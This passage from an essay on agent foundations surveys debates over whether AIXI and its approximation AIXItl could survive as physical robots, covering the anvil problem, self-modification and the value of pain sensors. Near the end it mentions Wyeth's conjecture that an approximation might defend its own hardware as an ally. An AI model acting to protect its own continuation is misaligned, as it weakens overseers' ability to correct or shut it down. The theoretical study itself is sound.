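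Soares also described a more realistic case. Rob can cheat Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up Rob's processor, and Omega refuses to cooperate with a hot robot. Rob would do best to cooperate without calculating. AIXI*tl* can't do this, since it searches through a vast number of programs at every step and has no way to stop. The same limitation could damage a robot even when no other agent is involved. If its processor were overheating, AIXI*tl* could learn to switch on a fan, but it couldn't decide to think less.

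Defenders answer that AIXI was never a blueprint. The third specialist called it a useful benchmark, and Wyeth calls it a limit point for agents with bounded resources. Wyeth also thinks the games are far-fetched and that people would do badly at them too. He imagines a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most patients couldn't produce it, because nobody can control individual neurons. The best they could do is direct their attention. Wyeth suggests giving a practical version of AIXI a similar ability, with an inner agent that chooses which calculations an outer agent runs.

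Soares claimed only that his games show AIXI*tl* is not an ideal design for a robot, and they do. They don't show that it would destroy itself. Both sides also switch between treating AIXI as a theoretical ideal and treating it as a design for a physical robot. The anvil story puts an uncomputable ideal in a breakable machine, while defenders who call AIXI an ideal still predict that approximations with bodies would protect those bodies.

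### Whether training and sensors count

Xia says that AIXI deserves credit for surviving even if it survives only because engineers gave it pain sensors and watched over it for years. Xia's reason is that Hutter's equations place no limit on what information reaches the agent through its senses, so a scanner or a pain sensor is just another source of percepts. Wyeth adds that evolution must have patched the same problems in people, partly through pain. He sees no reason to forbid small patches to AIXI if we expect roboticists to work around such problems in other designs.

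Bensinger argues that the patches solve the problem the theory was supposed to solve, and that an agent's superior intelligence is of little help if it has to rely on its programmers' foresight. Soares objects, more technically, that if engineers connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its own source code, the result is no longer AIXI*tl* after the first step, and nobody can be sure that the new program will still have a model of its environment.

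This suggests a way to sort the additions, by whether the theorems about AIXI survive them.

| Addition | What it changes | Do AIXI's learning guarantees survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain sensors, a scanner, years of lessons | The percepts | Yes |
| Recalculating past choices | Behaviour after off-policy histories | Yes, by Wyeth's theorem |
| A cautious prior that keeps every hypothesis | The starting weights | Yes for predictions, though the agent may act very differently |
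| Control over its own program | The rule by which it acts | Not after it rewrites itself |

By this test, lessons and sensors are part of AIXI's life, as school and nerves are part of a person's, and don't make it a different agent.

One of Soares's commenters proposed a case that is harder to classify. The robot saves a backup of its whole state, AIXI*tl* writes a program, and the robot runs that program to the end and then restores the backup. The commenter insisted that this was still AIXI*tl*, because each program is just an action from its side of the boundary. The setup lets the robot change its own code temporarily. But the commenter admitted that this AIXI*tl* still doesn't understand that it might die, and that it has no control over the backup it depends on.

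### Whether critics owe an alternative

Bensinger gives the strongest version of this complaint to Xia, who tells him that "Let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker, not an algorithm. She adds that if nothing better is possible, AIXI's failing isn't much of a flaw. Wyeth makes a similar complaint about the critics' mathematics and begs them to prove theorems. V_V urged Soares's institute to submit its arguments to peer-reviewed journals, where he thought referees would probably settle the matter.

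Bensinger answers that a flaw is still a flaw even if his own proposal turns out to be worse. This is fair, because someone can show that a design will fail without offering another one.

However, Bensinger also claims that AIXI would fail *because* it is Cartesian. To support this, he needs a non-Cartesian agent that does better with the same data. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether AIXI fails because of its bias or because of the ignorance that every learner starts with. jimrandomh's proposal faced the same demand for an alternative. Houshalter replied that predicting a sensory channel is straightforward, but that he wouldn't know where to begin with a program that could find a copy of itself inside its model of the universe. Later theories that put the agent inside its hypotheses partly meet this demand, but none has a theorem about an agent's first encounter with an anvil.

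### What mathematics or experiment could settle

The other disagreements have answers, though nobody knows them yet. The second specialist estimated that AIXI initially assigns a probability of about $2^{-K(t)}$ to dying at step $t$, or about one in a million if the step takes 20 bits to describe. He thought that suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, and asked for a formal proof or disproof. Martin and colleagues later proved a bound on how often AIXI can expect death and survive, but it doesn't rule this out.

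People also disagree about approximations. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if the world had enough computing power for AIXI*tl*, it would also contain programs of similar size that AIXI*tl* couldn't model. Wyeth replied that an approximation can predict what it can't calculate fairly well by treating it as partly random. He thinks a good approximation would form many accurate beliefs about its own hardware, perhaps even that the hardware runs an approximation of AIXI that is trying to maximize the same reward. It might then defend that hardware as it would an ally. He offers this as a question, because he finds it hard to work out what happens at the boundary where the agent watches its own choices take effect.
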